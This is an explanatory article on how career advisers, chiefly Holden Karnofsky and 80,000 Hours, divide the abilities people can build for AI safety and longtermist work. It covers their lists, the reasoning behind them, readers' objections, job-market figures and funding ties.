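# Lists of broad aptitudes in AI safety and longtermist career advice

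## What an aptitude list is and who writes one

An aptitude list names broad abilities, such as running an organisation, doing research or explaining ideas to the public, that a person can build in many jobs and later apply to a problem they care about. Career advisers have published several since 2021 for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The lists have between three and about a dozen entries. They are meant for people deciding what to study, which job to take or when to give up on a line of work, and the way an author divides the categories can strongly affect these decisions.

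### Cause, path and aptitude

Suppose a new graduate wants to manage operations (the budgets, hiring, offices and schedules that keep an organisation working) and worries about the risks of AI. She has been offered a job as a project coordinator at a fast-growing logistics company of sixty people, and another as a research assistant at a small AI policy group for nine months. Which one her adviser recommends depends on whether the adviser starts from the kind of work she wants to do or the problem she worries about.

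An adviser who starts from causes, meaning problem areas such as AI safety, pandemics and global poverty, asks which problem matters most. If her answer is AI, the adviser would recommend the policy group, even though she would spend nine months on work she doesn't much want to do. If neither offer involved AI, the adviser would tell her to look for one that did and, if she found none, to move on to the next most important problem.

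A path is more specific. It is a route to a particular role on a particular problem, so she would name an endpoint, perhaps chief operating officer of an AI safety institute ten years from now, and work backwards. The research post might introduce her to her future employers, while the logistics job might look better on her CV. Which job is better depends on what those employers want, and on whether the institute will exist and have the vacancy when she is ready.

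Starting from aptitudes, the adviser asks what she could become very good at and where she would learn it fastest. This favors the logistics company, because a small, growing firm lets a junior employee try many kinds of work. At this stage, it hardly matters that the firm moves parcels rather than working on AI. She would judge her progress by her raises, her promotions and what her closest colleagues say about her, and try a different ability if these signs were discouraging. She would move into AI later, once she has become a manager and an AI company or a safety nonprofit needs one.

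Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large grantmaking organisation when he published his list in 2021, preferred to start with aptitudes because he thought a young person learns too little from the other two approaches. Whether a job is open in a given cause depends largely on luck, so a rejection is poor evidence about ability. A good first year on a twenty-year plan is also poor evidence about how year fifteen will go. But a project manager who keeps getting promoted will probably keep improving at managing projects. When an interviewer pressed Karnofsky on why aptitudes give clearer feedback, he admitted that he was not really sure.

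Karnofsky gives an invented example of two people who manage projects. One hopes to learn the skills that will get her hired by one of a few organisations whose mission she shares, while the other only wants to find out whether she is any good at the work. Twenty years later, those organisations have all the managers they need, and the useful opening is a job nobody had foreseen, perhaps at an AI company where a valued employee gets a say in important decisions. Karnofsky argues that the second manager had asked the right question. The example slightly overstates his case, since the first manager would also have learned to manage projects.

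He conceded that the line between paths and aptitudes is fuzzy. An academic career, for example, has fixed stages and a known endpoint, so building the aptitude and following the path are nearly the same. Paths also have a practical appeal. Staff at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had found that most readers wanted the most concrete instruction possible, ideally the name of a specific job. An aptitude is more abstract than a job or a path, so it leaves the reader more to work out.

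### Personal fit, and two meanings of "aptitude"

Choosing by aptitude puts a lot of weight on personal fit, or how well someone is likely to do at a kind of work compared with other people and with the other things she could do. In *The most useful skills for making a difference*, 80,000 Hours advises readers to choose from its list mainly by whether they can learn a skill quickly, stick with it and have a chance of excelling. It argues that each skill has so many uses that the skills probably differ little in usefulness, while one person's fit for them varies a great deal.

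Karnofsky had reached a similar view in 2021, guessing that the gap between outstanding and struggling people within one aptitude mostly outweighs the gaps between aptitudes. An adviser who accepts this can publish a list without ranking it, but the reasoning holds only while the categories are broad. If "research" were split into thirty specialities, some may well be far more useful than others.

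Psychologists use the word "aptitude" to mean a person's potential to learn something. They try to measure that potential with tests, typically timed problems in verbal, numerical or spatial reasoning, whose scores are supposed to predict who will do well in training. Karnofsky uses the word for clusters of abilities that people acquire, such as information security. The only test he proposed was to do the work for a while, often one to three years, and see how it goes.

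The advice uses the term "personal fit" for what psychologists call aptitude. Here, an aptitude is something a graduate builds, and her personal fit is a forecast of how well she will build it. 80,000 Hours mostly avoids confusion between the two meanings of "aptitude" by calling its categories skills or skill sets.

### The movement behind the lists

Most of this advice grew out of effective altruism. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, describes it in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* as both a philanthropic movement that urges people to give where each dollar seems to do the most good and a social movement that values empiricism, impartiality and sometimes technocracy. Effective altruists apply the same reasoning to working hours as to money, so the movement also produces career advice.

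Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, usually justified by the fact that far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Many longtermists rank AI among their top concerns because they think an AI disaster could be permanent. Karnofsky addressed his list to longtermists, but most of it would be just as useful to someone who worries about AI only for the sake of people now living, or to a graduate with two job offers and no view about the far future.

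### Where people do AI safety work

In 2021, Karnofsky warned readers that relatively few jobs aimed directly at longtermist goals, and that building an aptitude did not guarantee getting one. AI safety now has something more like a labour market. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 openings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations.

AI companies are the most visible employers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek posted 645 of the openings between them. Their staff study how models behave, test them for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Another 440 openings came from 53 nonprofits, including research organisations, think tanks that write policy proposals, and charities that train newcomers. Public bodies posted 386, including 215 from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Universities posted 229.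 More than half of all the openings came from other employers, particularly small companies.

These employers want different things from the same person. A think tank with a dozen staff may need one operations manager to handle payroll, visas and the annual conference, while a company with thousands of employees can hire a specialist for each. A figure for "demand for operations" therefore means little unless you know which employers it covers. The mix of employers with openings also changes over time. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the preceding year and more at Google DeepMind. It also warned that employers often want people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them, so those jobs never reach the job board.

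Karnofsky has come to think that the range of useful work is much wider than it used to be. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described a shift from theorising and persuasion to large numbers of concrete projects with clear goals. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, began his summary with the line "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". By then Karnofsky worked for Anthropic, which posted 253 of the openings on the board, so a reader might discount his optimism slightly. But if he is even roughly right, an ability's absence from a list is weak evidence that it is useless.

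### The list-makers and their money

In 2021, Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded after co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky was therefore writing as a funder whose job was to decide which people and projects to back.

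Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*, his main task at the company is designing the Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and his Carnegie Endowment profile discloses financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are relevant to the list because in 2021 he named both companies as places where software engineers could work directly on safety research.

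80,000 Hours publishes a list of skills and runs the job board, where it labels each posting with one or more skill tags, so it produces two of the schemes in use. Its *Survey results* (2025) mentions more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers and over 300 AI safety roles then open on the board.

Much of 80,000 Hours' money comes from Karnofsky's former employer, Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations at about £45 million by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the funder recorded grants of $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky about his list in 2021, he was a leader of its largest funder, and it told listeners so. The 80,000 Hours job board also lists the funder as an employer, and its entry there, *Coefficient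 Giving*, carries a similar disclaimer.

Nothing suggests that the funder dictated anyone's categories. Karnofsky offered his list as an alternative to the way 80,000 Hours organised careers, and the two discussed their differences in public. But these advisers share funding, readers and a view of which problems matter, so agreement between their lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

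MATS Research prepares people for careers in AI safety research. It describes itself as a field-building organisation, one that recruits, trains and connects people so that a research field can grow. In the last quarter of 2025 it held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn how to prepare candidates better for employment, and it used them to identify three types of researcher. MATS has to train people whom those employers will accept, and its types describe members of technical research teams. They don't cover the graduate with the logistics offer, who has no technical training.

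### Three questions for any list

Karnofsky based his categories on years of watching careers go well or badly, MATS based its categories on what employers said, and 80,000 Hours based its categories on tagged vacancies. Each method has limits. A funder like Karnofsky knows best the sort of people who approach funders, employers describe whoever they are struggling to hire this year, and a count of vacancies misses jobs filled through private introductions.

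The categories can overlap. A graduate who ends up running the schedule and budget of a security team at an AI company could come under organisation building, information security or both, and any figure for the demand for either depends on how people classify her.

Karnofsky wrote that he had almost certainly failed to think of some promising aptitudes, and 80,000 Hours calls its own list nowhere near comprehensive. Finding that one list omits a skill therefore proves little. It would be more telling if several lists, drawn up in different ways, all omitted the same kinds of work.

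## Holden Karnofsky's list of 2021

Karnofsky's *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021) listed nine aptitudes. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 June and said he had spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours had. For each aptitude, he described the work, suggested ways to try it and explained how beginners could tell whether they were on track. For most, he also named people who had done well.

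### How he chose the entries

Karnofsky wanted aptitudes with relatively high potential to contribute directly to longtermist goals. When a reader suggested adding negotiation, he added that he had mostly picked abilities that people can try early, stick with if things go well, and fairly reliably build a career on, even if they never find a longtermist job. He thought negotiation seemed like something managers and officials tend to develop later. This condition favours abilities that ordinary employers will pay a beginner to practise over those that people mostly acquire in mid-career.

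Another reader, ambivalent about longtermism, objected that the first five entries suited anyone who wanted to do good, and would have preferred a list for all effective altruists. Karnofsky replied that longtermism was what he thought about most and probably the hardest area to choose a career in. He also doubted that he could cover all of effective altruism without noticeable gaps. Even within longtermism, he thought some aptitudes missing from his list looked unpromising in 2021 but might matter later.

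In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the list, Robert Wiblin asked Karnofsky what he had seen that made him believe in the approach. Karnofsky said that it was hard for anyone to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice, and that he had mostly looked at people who were doing great things and asked how they had got there. His examples were himself; his wife, who had learned to manage people at technology companies before she moved into AI; and his staff at Open Philanthropy. He acknowledged that his staff could just as well illustrate the path approach, because they had taken jobs in which they expected to do a lot of good. Wiblin said much the same of many people he knew.

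A large funder is less likely to know people who developed the same aptitudes but didn't succeed. His examples are therefore decent evidence that an aptitude can lead to important work, but not of how often it does.

### The nine entries

Organisation building, running and boosting is the first aptitude on the list and by far the broadest. It covers a dozen specialisms that all sorts of organisations need, from project management, recruiting and fundraising to office management, accounting and corporate law. A beginner can start wherever someone will hire her, preferably at a small, growing organisation. She can often move between specialisms later, though less easily into or out of communications, finance or law. She is on track if she does well by ordinary standards, and Karnofsky thinks one of the best signs is that her closest colleagues would recommend her warmly and are impressive themselves.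 He told 80,000 Hours that he would start urging her to work on AI once she knows what she is good at and has stopped improving quickly.

Political and bureaucratic aptitudes suit people who want to rise to an influential post in a government or a body such as the World Bank. An organisation builder mostly helps an employer reach goals it already has, while a longtermist official hopes to get their institution to give more weight to the long-run future. Karnofsky tells readers to pick the institution first, by asking where they could stay reasonably happy for a long time while playing by its rules. He says almost any job there will do as a start. He is wary of going straight to graduate school, where students can spend years without learning much about the career, and suggests trying a junior post first. To judge their progress, people can look at how fast they are advancing by the institution's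 own standards and whether they can keep going, since much of advancement in government comes from staying and consistently meeting expectations.

The third entry is conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics. Karnofsky means answering questions that longtermists have to act on, such as which causes deserve priority, when AI might transform the world, or which applicants should get a grant. He considers this one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, because it takes so much self-direction. People can try it without a job offer by choosing a question, studying it until they have a view of their own, publishing their reasoning and discussing it with whoever responds.

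A reader might write about the odds of a nuclear winter this century. Karnofsky warns that such questions tend to expand, since the answer depends on the odds of a nuclear war, the amount of soot a typical bomb would throw up, and other factors. It is fine to write about just one of these smaller questions, or about a widely accepted argument, because setting out such an argument in detail often exposes gaps that nobody has paid much attention to.

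The researcher is on track if she keeps producing written work, which Karnofsky expects to be the hardest part for many people. She should also believe that she has made several new and valid points, hear from people she respects that they agree, and be meeting people who could lead her to funding or a job. His rough guess is that someone very well suited to the work could mostly get there in a year full time, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time route adds up to only five to seven months of full-time work, a difference he attributes to the thinking people do in the background between working days. He counts from when someone sets the time aside, so weeks spent failing to write anything are included.

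One reader asked where this aptitude leads, given that the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to be doing about the same thing as eight years earlier. Karnofsky replied that many researchers learn to take on vaguer and more important questions, and some go on to hire and train others. But he didn't think this aptitude was the most likely to offer steady advancement, and he expected some people to have their best ideas early.

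Communicators explain well-founded ideas to a particular audience. Karnofsky's examples include journalists, podcasters, authors of popular books, and think tank staff who make ideas compelling to policymakers. He suggests that a beginner ask what type of people she understands and communicates with better than most longtermists do. She can then take any job that involves communicating with those people and getting regular feedback, whatever the subject, or start a blog or podcast. Conventional success in the field and a following of her own are both good signs. After two to three years, she should have a fairly good idea of how she is doing.

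Karnofsky uses "entrepreneur" to mean someone who sets out to build an organisation that could carry on without her. A researcher who founds an institute mainly to be left alone with her research doesn't count. Founders have to do many things just well enough, usually with little training, and save their energy for the few that deserve to be done properly. He thinks the best founder is so convinced that an organisation should exist that she can hardly imagine working on anything else. A reader without such an idea should probably take a job and wait for one. A reader who has one can learn a lot from trying it, even if it is an ordinary technology start-up, but it may be ten years or more before she can responsibly leave. In the first couple of years, she is doing reasonably well if the organisation's finances are sound, nothing has gone badly wrong and good people want to work there. After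 that, Karnofsky thinks, how well an organisation is doing is a big judgment call.

A commenter noticed that charities from the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship seemed to have done better than this advice would predict. An incubator gives founders ideas and training, so strong initial conviction may matter less there.

Community building means bringing together people with shared interests so that they become more committed to those interests and can help one another. It includes running local groups, organising conferences and introducing people. A beginner can start immediately in her free time with a community she already belongs to, and look for funding if the group thrives. Karnofsky found it harder to say what counts as being on track here. For a group that holds meetups, he would look for double-digit regular attendance within one to three years, including a handful of highly promising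 people who seem likely to give much of their careers to longtermist work. An organiser of one-off events can check who comes back and who recommends the events to friends.

For software engineering, Karnofsky recommends almost any programming job, preferably with the most talented colleagues possible. For information security, which means protecting data from people who shouldn't see or alter it, he recommends security research or a security job at any company, ideally a major technology firm. He judges progress in both fields by the same signs as in organisation building.

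Academia is last on the list. Academics pick a field fairly early, earn a doctorate, publish and aim for tenure. Along the way they may do relevant research, raise the standing of longtermist ideas in their field, advise governments or teach. In some fields, especially AI, early success can also lead to a job in industry. Karnofsky encourages beginners to choose topics that will help them succeed by traditional standards, even if the topics have little to do with the long-run future. As in government, people are on track if they are advancing quickly by the institution's standards.

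Karnofsky acknowledged in the post that information security, like academia, is close to being a path. In the interview he said more bluntly that an economist who wants to be a professor should simply get an economics doctorate: "My framework has nothing to add." Both are on the list because the work is useful, even though the idea of an aptitude does little to help anyone choosing it.

Six of the nine on-track tests measure conventional success, meaning success by the standards of an employer, an institution or a trade. The exceptions are research, entrepreneurship and community building. This makes the list easy to use, since a boss who has never heard of longtermism can tell a junior manager how she is doing. But most readers are then testing whether they are good at their jobs, and have to trust that the ability will later be useful for longtermist work.

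Karnofsky thought that readers whose abilities never lead to a longtermist job could still do a lot of good by introducing friends to longtermist ideas, improving the community's events, donating, or raising children. They could also stay ready to change jobs if an unexpected opening came up. He considered this readiness valuable, and rare because it takes savings and a willingness to give up pay and status late in a career.

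### Does the choice of aptitude matter much?

Karnofsky expected readers to ask which aptitude does the most good, and answered that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them." He told 80,000 Hours that for almost any two aptitudes on his list, he would probably rather have someone good at the first than someone okay at the second. He applied this only to the kinds of abilities he had listed, and thought many others were much less likely to lead to useful work.

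Karnofsky's reasoning is mainly about the job market. Employers want incredible people far more than great ones, great people far more than good ones, and so on. Successful people also meet other successful people, which brings them offers they couldn't have planned for. AI companies, for instance, want impressive people on their boards, and many of those people became known in other fields.

Karnofsky gives no data for the claim, and he says that any attempt to rank the aptitudes by impact would produce "pretty wild guesses" that depend on his current views about causes and on a world that could change quickly. If he can only guess wildly at the differences, his confidence that they are small is a little odd. In the interview he made a more careful argument. He thinks people usually can't predict the differences between causes or paths well enough for these to outweigh the differences in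 how good they will be at the work, or that the two are at least comparable. This seems much easier to defend, because the differences between aptitudes could be very large and still not help a 22-year-old who can't see them in advance. But she also has to predict how good she will be at each kind of work, which is why the on-track tests matter so much.

Even if the original claim is true, it doesn't follow that people should choose by personal fit. Suppose Asha's impact would score 100 as an organisation builder and 80 as a communicator, while Ben's would score 10 and 8. Their scores differ tenfold in each aptitude, and each person's scores differ much less between aptitudes, just as Karnofsky says. Yet both should become organisation builders, and considering personal fit wouldn't change either person's choice.

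If Asha and Ben swapped communication scores, so that Asha got 8 and Ben got 80, the spread within each aptitude would stay the same, but Ben would do eight times as much good by becoming a communicator. His choice depends on how much his own performance differs between aptitudes, which the spread between people doesn't measure.

Testing which case is closer to the truth would require data on the same people in more than one kind of work. For example, a study could follow a few hundred people who moved from research into management and check whether the best researchers became the best managers. If they did, general ability would explain most of the spread, and it would matter more which aptitude is most useful. If the two rankings were mostly unrelated, the case for Karnofsky's advice to choose by fit would be much stronger.

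Measuring impact would be the hard part. Data on pay and promotions are easy to collect, but they measure what employers value. A survey of people currently in each job would also understate the spread, because many who did badly would already have left.

### "Minimize N", and combining aptitudes

Karnofsky offers two rules of thumb for choosing. The first is "Minimize N", where N is the number of people who are more in demand for an aptitude than you are. He also puts this more simply as "Do what you'll succeed at." The graduate choosing between the logistics company and the policy group might have 5,000 people ahead of her as a researcher, 2,000 as a communicator and 800 as an organisation builder, in which case the rule favours building organisations. She can't know these numbers, but she may be able to guess their order from how easily she gets offers and how she compares with her colleagues.

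Taken literally, the rule leaves out how many jobs there are. If 800 people are ahead of her as an organisation builder and employers want 1,000, she should find work. If only 20 people are ahead of her at explaining AI policy to Welsh farmers, but just one charity wants someone to do it, she probably won't. Karnofsky addressed this separately in the interview, warning people away from jobs that everyone wants, such as certain kinds of entertainment, unless nothing could dissuade them.

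His second rule is to take intuitions and feelings seriously. He thinks people learn faster when they follow their curiosity, though he doesn't claim that their instincts about what to try next are usually correct, and he expects most good careers to include finding out that some job wasn't what the person had pictured. He generally wouldn't let an estimate of impact override such an instinct, but he told 80,000 Hours that impact should carry some weight. He would recommend basketball to someone who could either win the sport's top individual award or barely finish a doctorate in AI, but in almost every realistic case he would recommend AI research over basketball.

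Wiblin worried about people who will never be exceptional at anything. Such a person might pass up important work she could do well to pursue whatever she was best at, and then not be good enough at it to enjoy the rewards of being outstanding. Karnofsky thought his advice still applied to these people, because being good brings better colleagues and more opportunities than being okay. He also thought the abilities on his list all seemed roughly comparable in importance, but this answers Wiblin's worry only for people who choose among those abilities.

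Some people can do jobs that others can't because they have two aptitudes, a combination Karnofsky calls a hybrid. A reasonably strong software engineer who is also a reasonably strong manager may contribute more by running a team of engineers than as an engineer or a non-technical manager. Research and communication are another common combination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in writing *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of advanced AI. Under the first rule, someone with two aptitudes can have a low N for the combination even if her N for each one alone is high. For example, 3,000 people might be ahead of her as engineers and 2,000 as managers, but only 100 at doing both.

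Karnofsky nevertheless advises against building several aptitudes at once early in a career, because specialising is powerful. He suggests starting with one, then adding another when it complements the first and improves the person's options. Beginners also then don't have to guess which combinations employers will want in ten years, which they are badly placed to predict.

### What readers objected to

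A reader who posts as Linch questioned the heavy reliance on conventional success. Linch estimated that over 60% of the longtermists they knew with doctorates from leading programmes regretted finishing them, as did over 80% of those with medical degrees. These figures cover only one person's acquaintances, and people who regret a degree can't know how they would have done without it. Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant to tell readers to collect the most impressive credentials they could. He was sceptical of advanced degrees for anyone who wasn't confident they wanted a career that requires one. For most entries, he meant signs like promotions and good relations with colleagues, which outsiders often can't see.

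Linch had also suggested that the two views could be reconciled, since many of these people were in longtermist research, where conventional success is a weaker signal than elsewhere. That fits the list quite well, because research is one of the three entries with its own test.

Linch's second objection was that years of steady improvement may be the wrong preparation for new fields. Some people did very well in cryptocurrency before 2019 because they were talented, saw the opportunity and rearranged their lives to take it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, amateur forecasters often did better than established experts, and Linch had the impression that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety. On this view, the most useful person in an emergency is a competent generalist who will drop everything to do whatever is needed, and short bursts of intense work are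 better practice for that than advancing in a well-established profession.

Karnofsky called this a good point and agreed that people can succeed with much less time in a new or neglected area. He was less sure that the most important problems would reliably arise in such areas. If advanced AI caused an emergency, he expected some openings for generalists, but many others would go to people who were already senior in AI companies or governments, knew how to run large projects, had big audiences, or had spent years working with large models. Nobody can reach those positions in a few months of hard work. He also doubted that people need much practice at dropping everything, though they do have to avoid becoming too attached to their current jobs. He accepted that joining a field where newcomers rise quickly could be an excellent move, because it brings a lot of responsibility early.

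Linch and Karnofsky disagree about what an emergency would be like. Linch's generalist looks better if an emergency mainly creates new tasks that nobody has trained for, while Karnofsky's advice is stronger if the important decisions are made by people who already hold positions of influence.

The harshest comment came from someone who had read the post about six months earlier and thought it had probably done their plans more harm than good. It had led them to think they could carry on more or less as before, with a slight focus on building a few aptitudes. They thought it would be better to work out which skills will be needed in the future and then learn those. They understood why an adviser would give safer advice to a large audience, but thought an exceptional person should aim more directly at what she wants to achieve. They added that people should be suspicious of career advice that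 leaves them doing roughly what they had already planned. They also admitted that they had neglected their own long-term skills since reading the post.

In the interview, Karnofsky described this effect as a benefit. He said that in career conversations he often ends up giving people permission to do what they wanted to do anyway. He hoped to spare them from taking a job because a calculation favoured it, hating it, burning out and then doing something they could stand. The post also ended by discouraging readers from making a radically different decision because of anyone's advice, which 80,000 Hours singled out as perhaps his most important point. A reader who carried on as before had therefore followed the post fairly closely. Whether that was a mistake depends on how good the original plan was, and a list of aptitudes is little help in judging that.

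A reader further into their career agreed with Karnofsky, arguing that a huge amount of what people learn in their first years at work has nothing to do with the subject, such as how to manage a boss or ask for help effectively. A problem that looks impossible to someone today may look manageable after three more years in a job, and they may not realise that inexperience was the obstacle.

The list also reached people through workshops. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)* is a 45-to-60-minute worksheet, loosely inspired by the post, which its creator ran for students and early-career participants at a Stanford Existential Risk Initiative conference. Participants first spend ten minutes on which problems matter most and which skills would solve them, and only later consider what they are or could become excellent at, which is where Karnofsky would have started. This order is closer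 to what the dissatisfied reader wanted, but ten minutes is very little time for the harder half.

### The same author sorts by job

On 10 February 2023 Karnofsky published another list on his blog, Cold Takes. He had argued that AI might make this century the most important in human history by speeding up science and technology enormously. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky 2023) lists eight groups of jobs he considered especially valuable for making that go well, with the skills each requires. Most of the 2021 aptitudes are still recognisable in the new list, but few are still separate categories.

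| Aptitude in 2021 | Where similar work appears in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Organisation building, running and boosting | Jobs at AI companies outside safety research and security |
| Political and bureaucratic | Two groups: government and the think tanks that advise it; political campaigns |
| Research on longtermist topics | Forecasting; open-ended thinking about AI risk, under "low-guidance" jobs |
| Communicator | No group of its own; spreading key messages is something to do alongside any job |
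| Entrepreneur | "Low-guidance" jobs, on projects that barely exist yet |
| Community building | "Meta" careers, which help other people learn about the issues and find useful jobs |
| Software engineering | Research and engineering on AI safety |
| Information security | Information security |
| Academia | No group of its own; university labs are one place to do safety research |

Organisation building changed the most between the two lists. It was the first and widest category in 2021, but in 2023 Karnofsky instead marked four of the eight groups as suitable for generalists. A reader who is good at running things can learn from the later list where she might work, but not which abilities to develop, and the list has no equivalent of the 2021 tests for whether she is on track. Information security changed little, probably because it was already close to being a career path.

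Sorting by job also made Karnofsky consider whether the work might do harm. Recruiting is simply a useful skill when treated as an aptitude, but a skilled recruiter at an AI company may help it build dangerous systems before anyone is ready for them. Karnofsky called that worry "a pretty reasonable take", but he also thought that a careful company might handle powerful AI better than its rivals, and that a valued employee might influence its decisions. He thought most of the jobs on the list sorted by job required people to form their own views about the risks, or at least to work for leaders whose judgment they trusted. Readers of the 2021 list have much less need to do this, since the early jobs it recommends often have nothing to do with AI.

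His advice about fit barely changed. He thought it was bad to rush into an AI job that was a mediocre fit, and better, if necessary, to build skills elsewhere while waiting for a great one. He had seen physicists and others move into safety research and succeed extremely quickly. The low-guidance jobs included developing safety standards for AI companies and educating their board members, and the only qualification he gave for them was that a reader should instantly think "That's me" on seeing the description. He had told would-be entrepreneurs something similar two years earlier.

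In January 2024, Karnofsky sorted the opportunities again, this time by employer, in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*. He looked for organisations with a strong AI focus and at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board, then added two smaller ones that he thought belonged. The list was close to what he would have written from memory. It included the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do), along with fellowships that lead into policy jobs in Washington. He now considered software engineering especially valuable, and thought strong engineers from any industry might suit several of these jobs. For generalists, he expected project management and research to be the most useful backgrounds.

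## 80,000 Hours' list of skill sets, 2021 to 2026

When Karnofsky posted his nine aptitudes in June 2021, 80,000 Hours was sorting careers into five categories. *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2021) listed research in relevant areas, government and policy, work at effective non-profits, applying an unusual strength to a needed niche, and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. Only research and government work look much like aptitudes. "Work at effective non-profits" names a type of employer, and both an accountant and a press officer could choose it. The needed niche could describe almost anyone who doesn't fit the other four categories.

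80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* introduced five key categories, which were deliberately broad so that almost every graduate would have at least one good option. It also listed ten "priority paths", narrower routes that 80,000 Hours thought could let the right person do an especially large amount of good.

A reader of Karnofsky's post asked what 80,000 Hours thought of it, and a staff member replied in the comments. The staff member thought that 80,000 Hours' five categories were too high-level and that the priority paths often overshadowed them. They agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky said about which talents to develop, but suspected that he put more weight on personal fit than 80,000 Hours did. They liked that his list was more specific and had practical advice on judging fit, and could see 80,000 Hours adapting some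 of it.

80,000 Hours published six skill profiles in September 2023, including ones on research, organisation building and communication, and added engineering that December. In February 2024 it announced a series of eight, which it said was partly inspired by Karnofsky's post and by discussions with him. The profiles explain how to start learning a skill and how to test your fit for it, much as his post did, and the series' FAQ reuses his example of the software engineer who can also manage people.

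Another motive, according to the announcement, was that staff thought many readers were choosing jobs for their immediate impact and underrating career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that let someone do more good later. They emphasised skills because the other kinds become much easier to get once a person has something useful to offer.

80,000 Hours also kept a set of five, but changed its contents. By May 2025, it listed earning to give, communicating ideas, research, government and policy, and organisation-building in *Which jobs help people the most?*, and told readers to think of each as a "valuable skill set". Earning to give is an odd fit for that description, since a surgeon and a software engineer can both do it using very different skills.

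### The eight skill sets

**Policy and political skills** help people get things done in the world's largest and most important institutions, particularly national governments. They include knowing how the system works and whom to talk to. This skill set is close to Karnofsky's political and bureaucratic aptitude.

**Organisation-building** covers management, operations, fundraising, entrepreneurship, and legal and financial oversight. 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* describes a career in which people first learn generally useful skills, such as finance or managing staff, then use them to build or found a high-impact organisation. 80,000 Hours thinks founding one could be even more valuable, but is particularly difficult early in a career.

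**Research** means learning to make intellectual advances on important questions. Hilton (2023) divides it into academic work on a discipline's fundamental questions, big-picture work on important questions that are harder to answer rigorously, and applied work on immediate practical problems. 80,000 Hours' *Research skills* suggests that personal fit may matter more for research than for the other skills, which Hilton attributes to how much researchers vary in what they produce.

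**Communicating ideas** means conveying important information in a compelling way. It is meant to help other people focus on the right things and work more effectively, so the skill is useful inside an organisation as well as with the public.

**Software and tech skills** begin with learning to code. People then use them to build software or analyse data relevant to a pressing problem.

**Engineering**, which later disappeared from the list, was for people who could speed up the development and use of technology that helps solve global problems. It covered mechanical engineers and others who work on physical things, whom Karnofsky's list did not cover.

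**Experience with an emerging power** means learning about a rising country, especially China, and using that knowledge to improve international coordination. 80,000 Hours has since mentioned India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, because it expects several powers to shape how the world handles AI and other problems.

**Expertise relevant to a top problem** is knowledge of a subject such as vaccinology, AI hardware or development economics. It can be very niche. 80,000 Hours cites anthropologists in the Ebola crisis, who understood how burial practices might spread the disease and how to change them.

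The last two entries are kinds of knowledge rather than kinds of work, unlike the other six. A China specialist has to use her knowledge somehow, and she could advise a minister, write papers or explain Chinese politics to journalists, but each of these belongs to another skill set. She therefore has to choose both a subject and a kind of work, which the list presents as one choice. It is also harder to say who would be a good fit for "experience with an emerging power", because someone might learn Mandarin quickly and enjoy living in Chengdu but be bad at policy work.

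Building expertise in a top problem also requires choosing a cause, a decision Karnofsky had tried to postpone. A manager can move from pandemics to AI fairly easily, but a vaccinologist who changes her mind about which problem matters most may have to start again.

### What had changed by August 2026

In November 2024, 80,000 Hours still listed all eight and recommended choosing "primarily based on which one you could be best at". By August 2026, it listed seven, without engineering, and recommended choosing by personal fit "as well as what's most likely to be useful in future".

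80,000 Hours gives no reason for either change on the skills page. It still had the engineering profile in its topic archive in October 2026. The closest it comes to an explanation is in its 2026 career guide, which lists engineering, "especially for pandemic prevention", in a secondary group of specialisms that 80,000 Hours considers less targeted at the most crucial gaps and, in some cases, less transferable.

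The new advice may have a similar origin. In 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely, while keeping its existing content online. AGI roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. An organisation that expects AGI soon has a reason to tell readers to think about which skills will still be useful, but this is a guess about its motives.

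The revision was incomplete. The August 2026 FAQ still says that people choosing from the list should focus on personal fit and, to a lesser extent, on back-up options, meaning what else the skill would let them do. It says they can mostly ignore usefulness, because 80,000 Hours already selected the entries for it, but the introduction tells readers to weigh usefulness too.

The older advice also had a practical weakness, because people can judge their fit only for work they have encountered. A mechanical engineer raised this problem when the series came out. They had chosen their field because they enjoyed physics at school and were good at it, but later found that they did at least as well at software and data analysis, which their school hadn't offered. Staff agreed and said they encouraged people to explore more.

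### The 2026 tests

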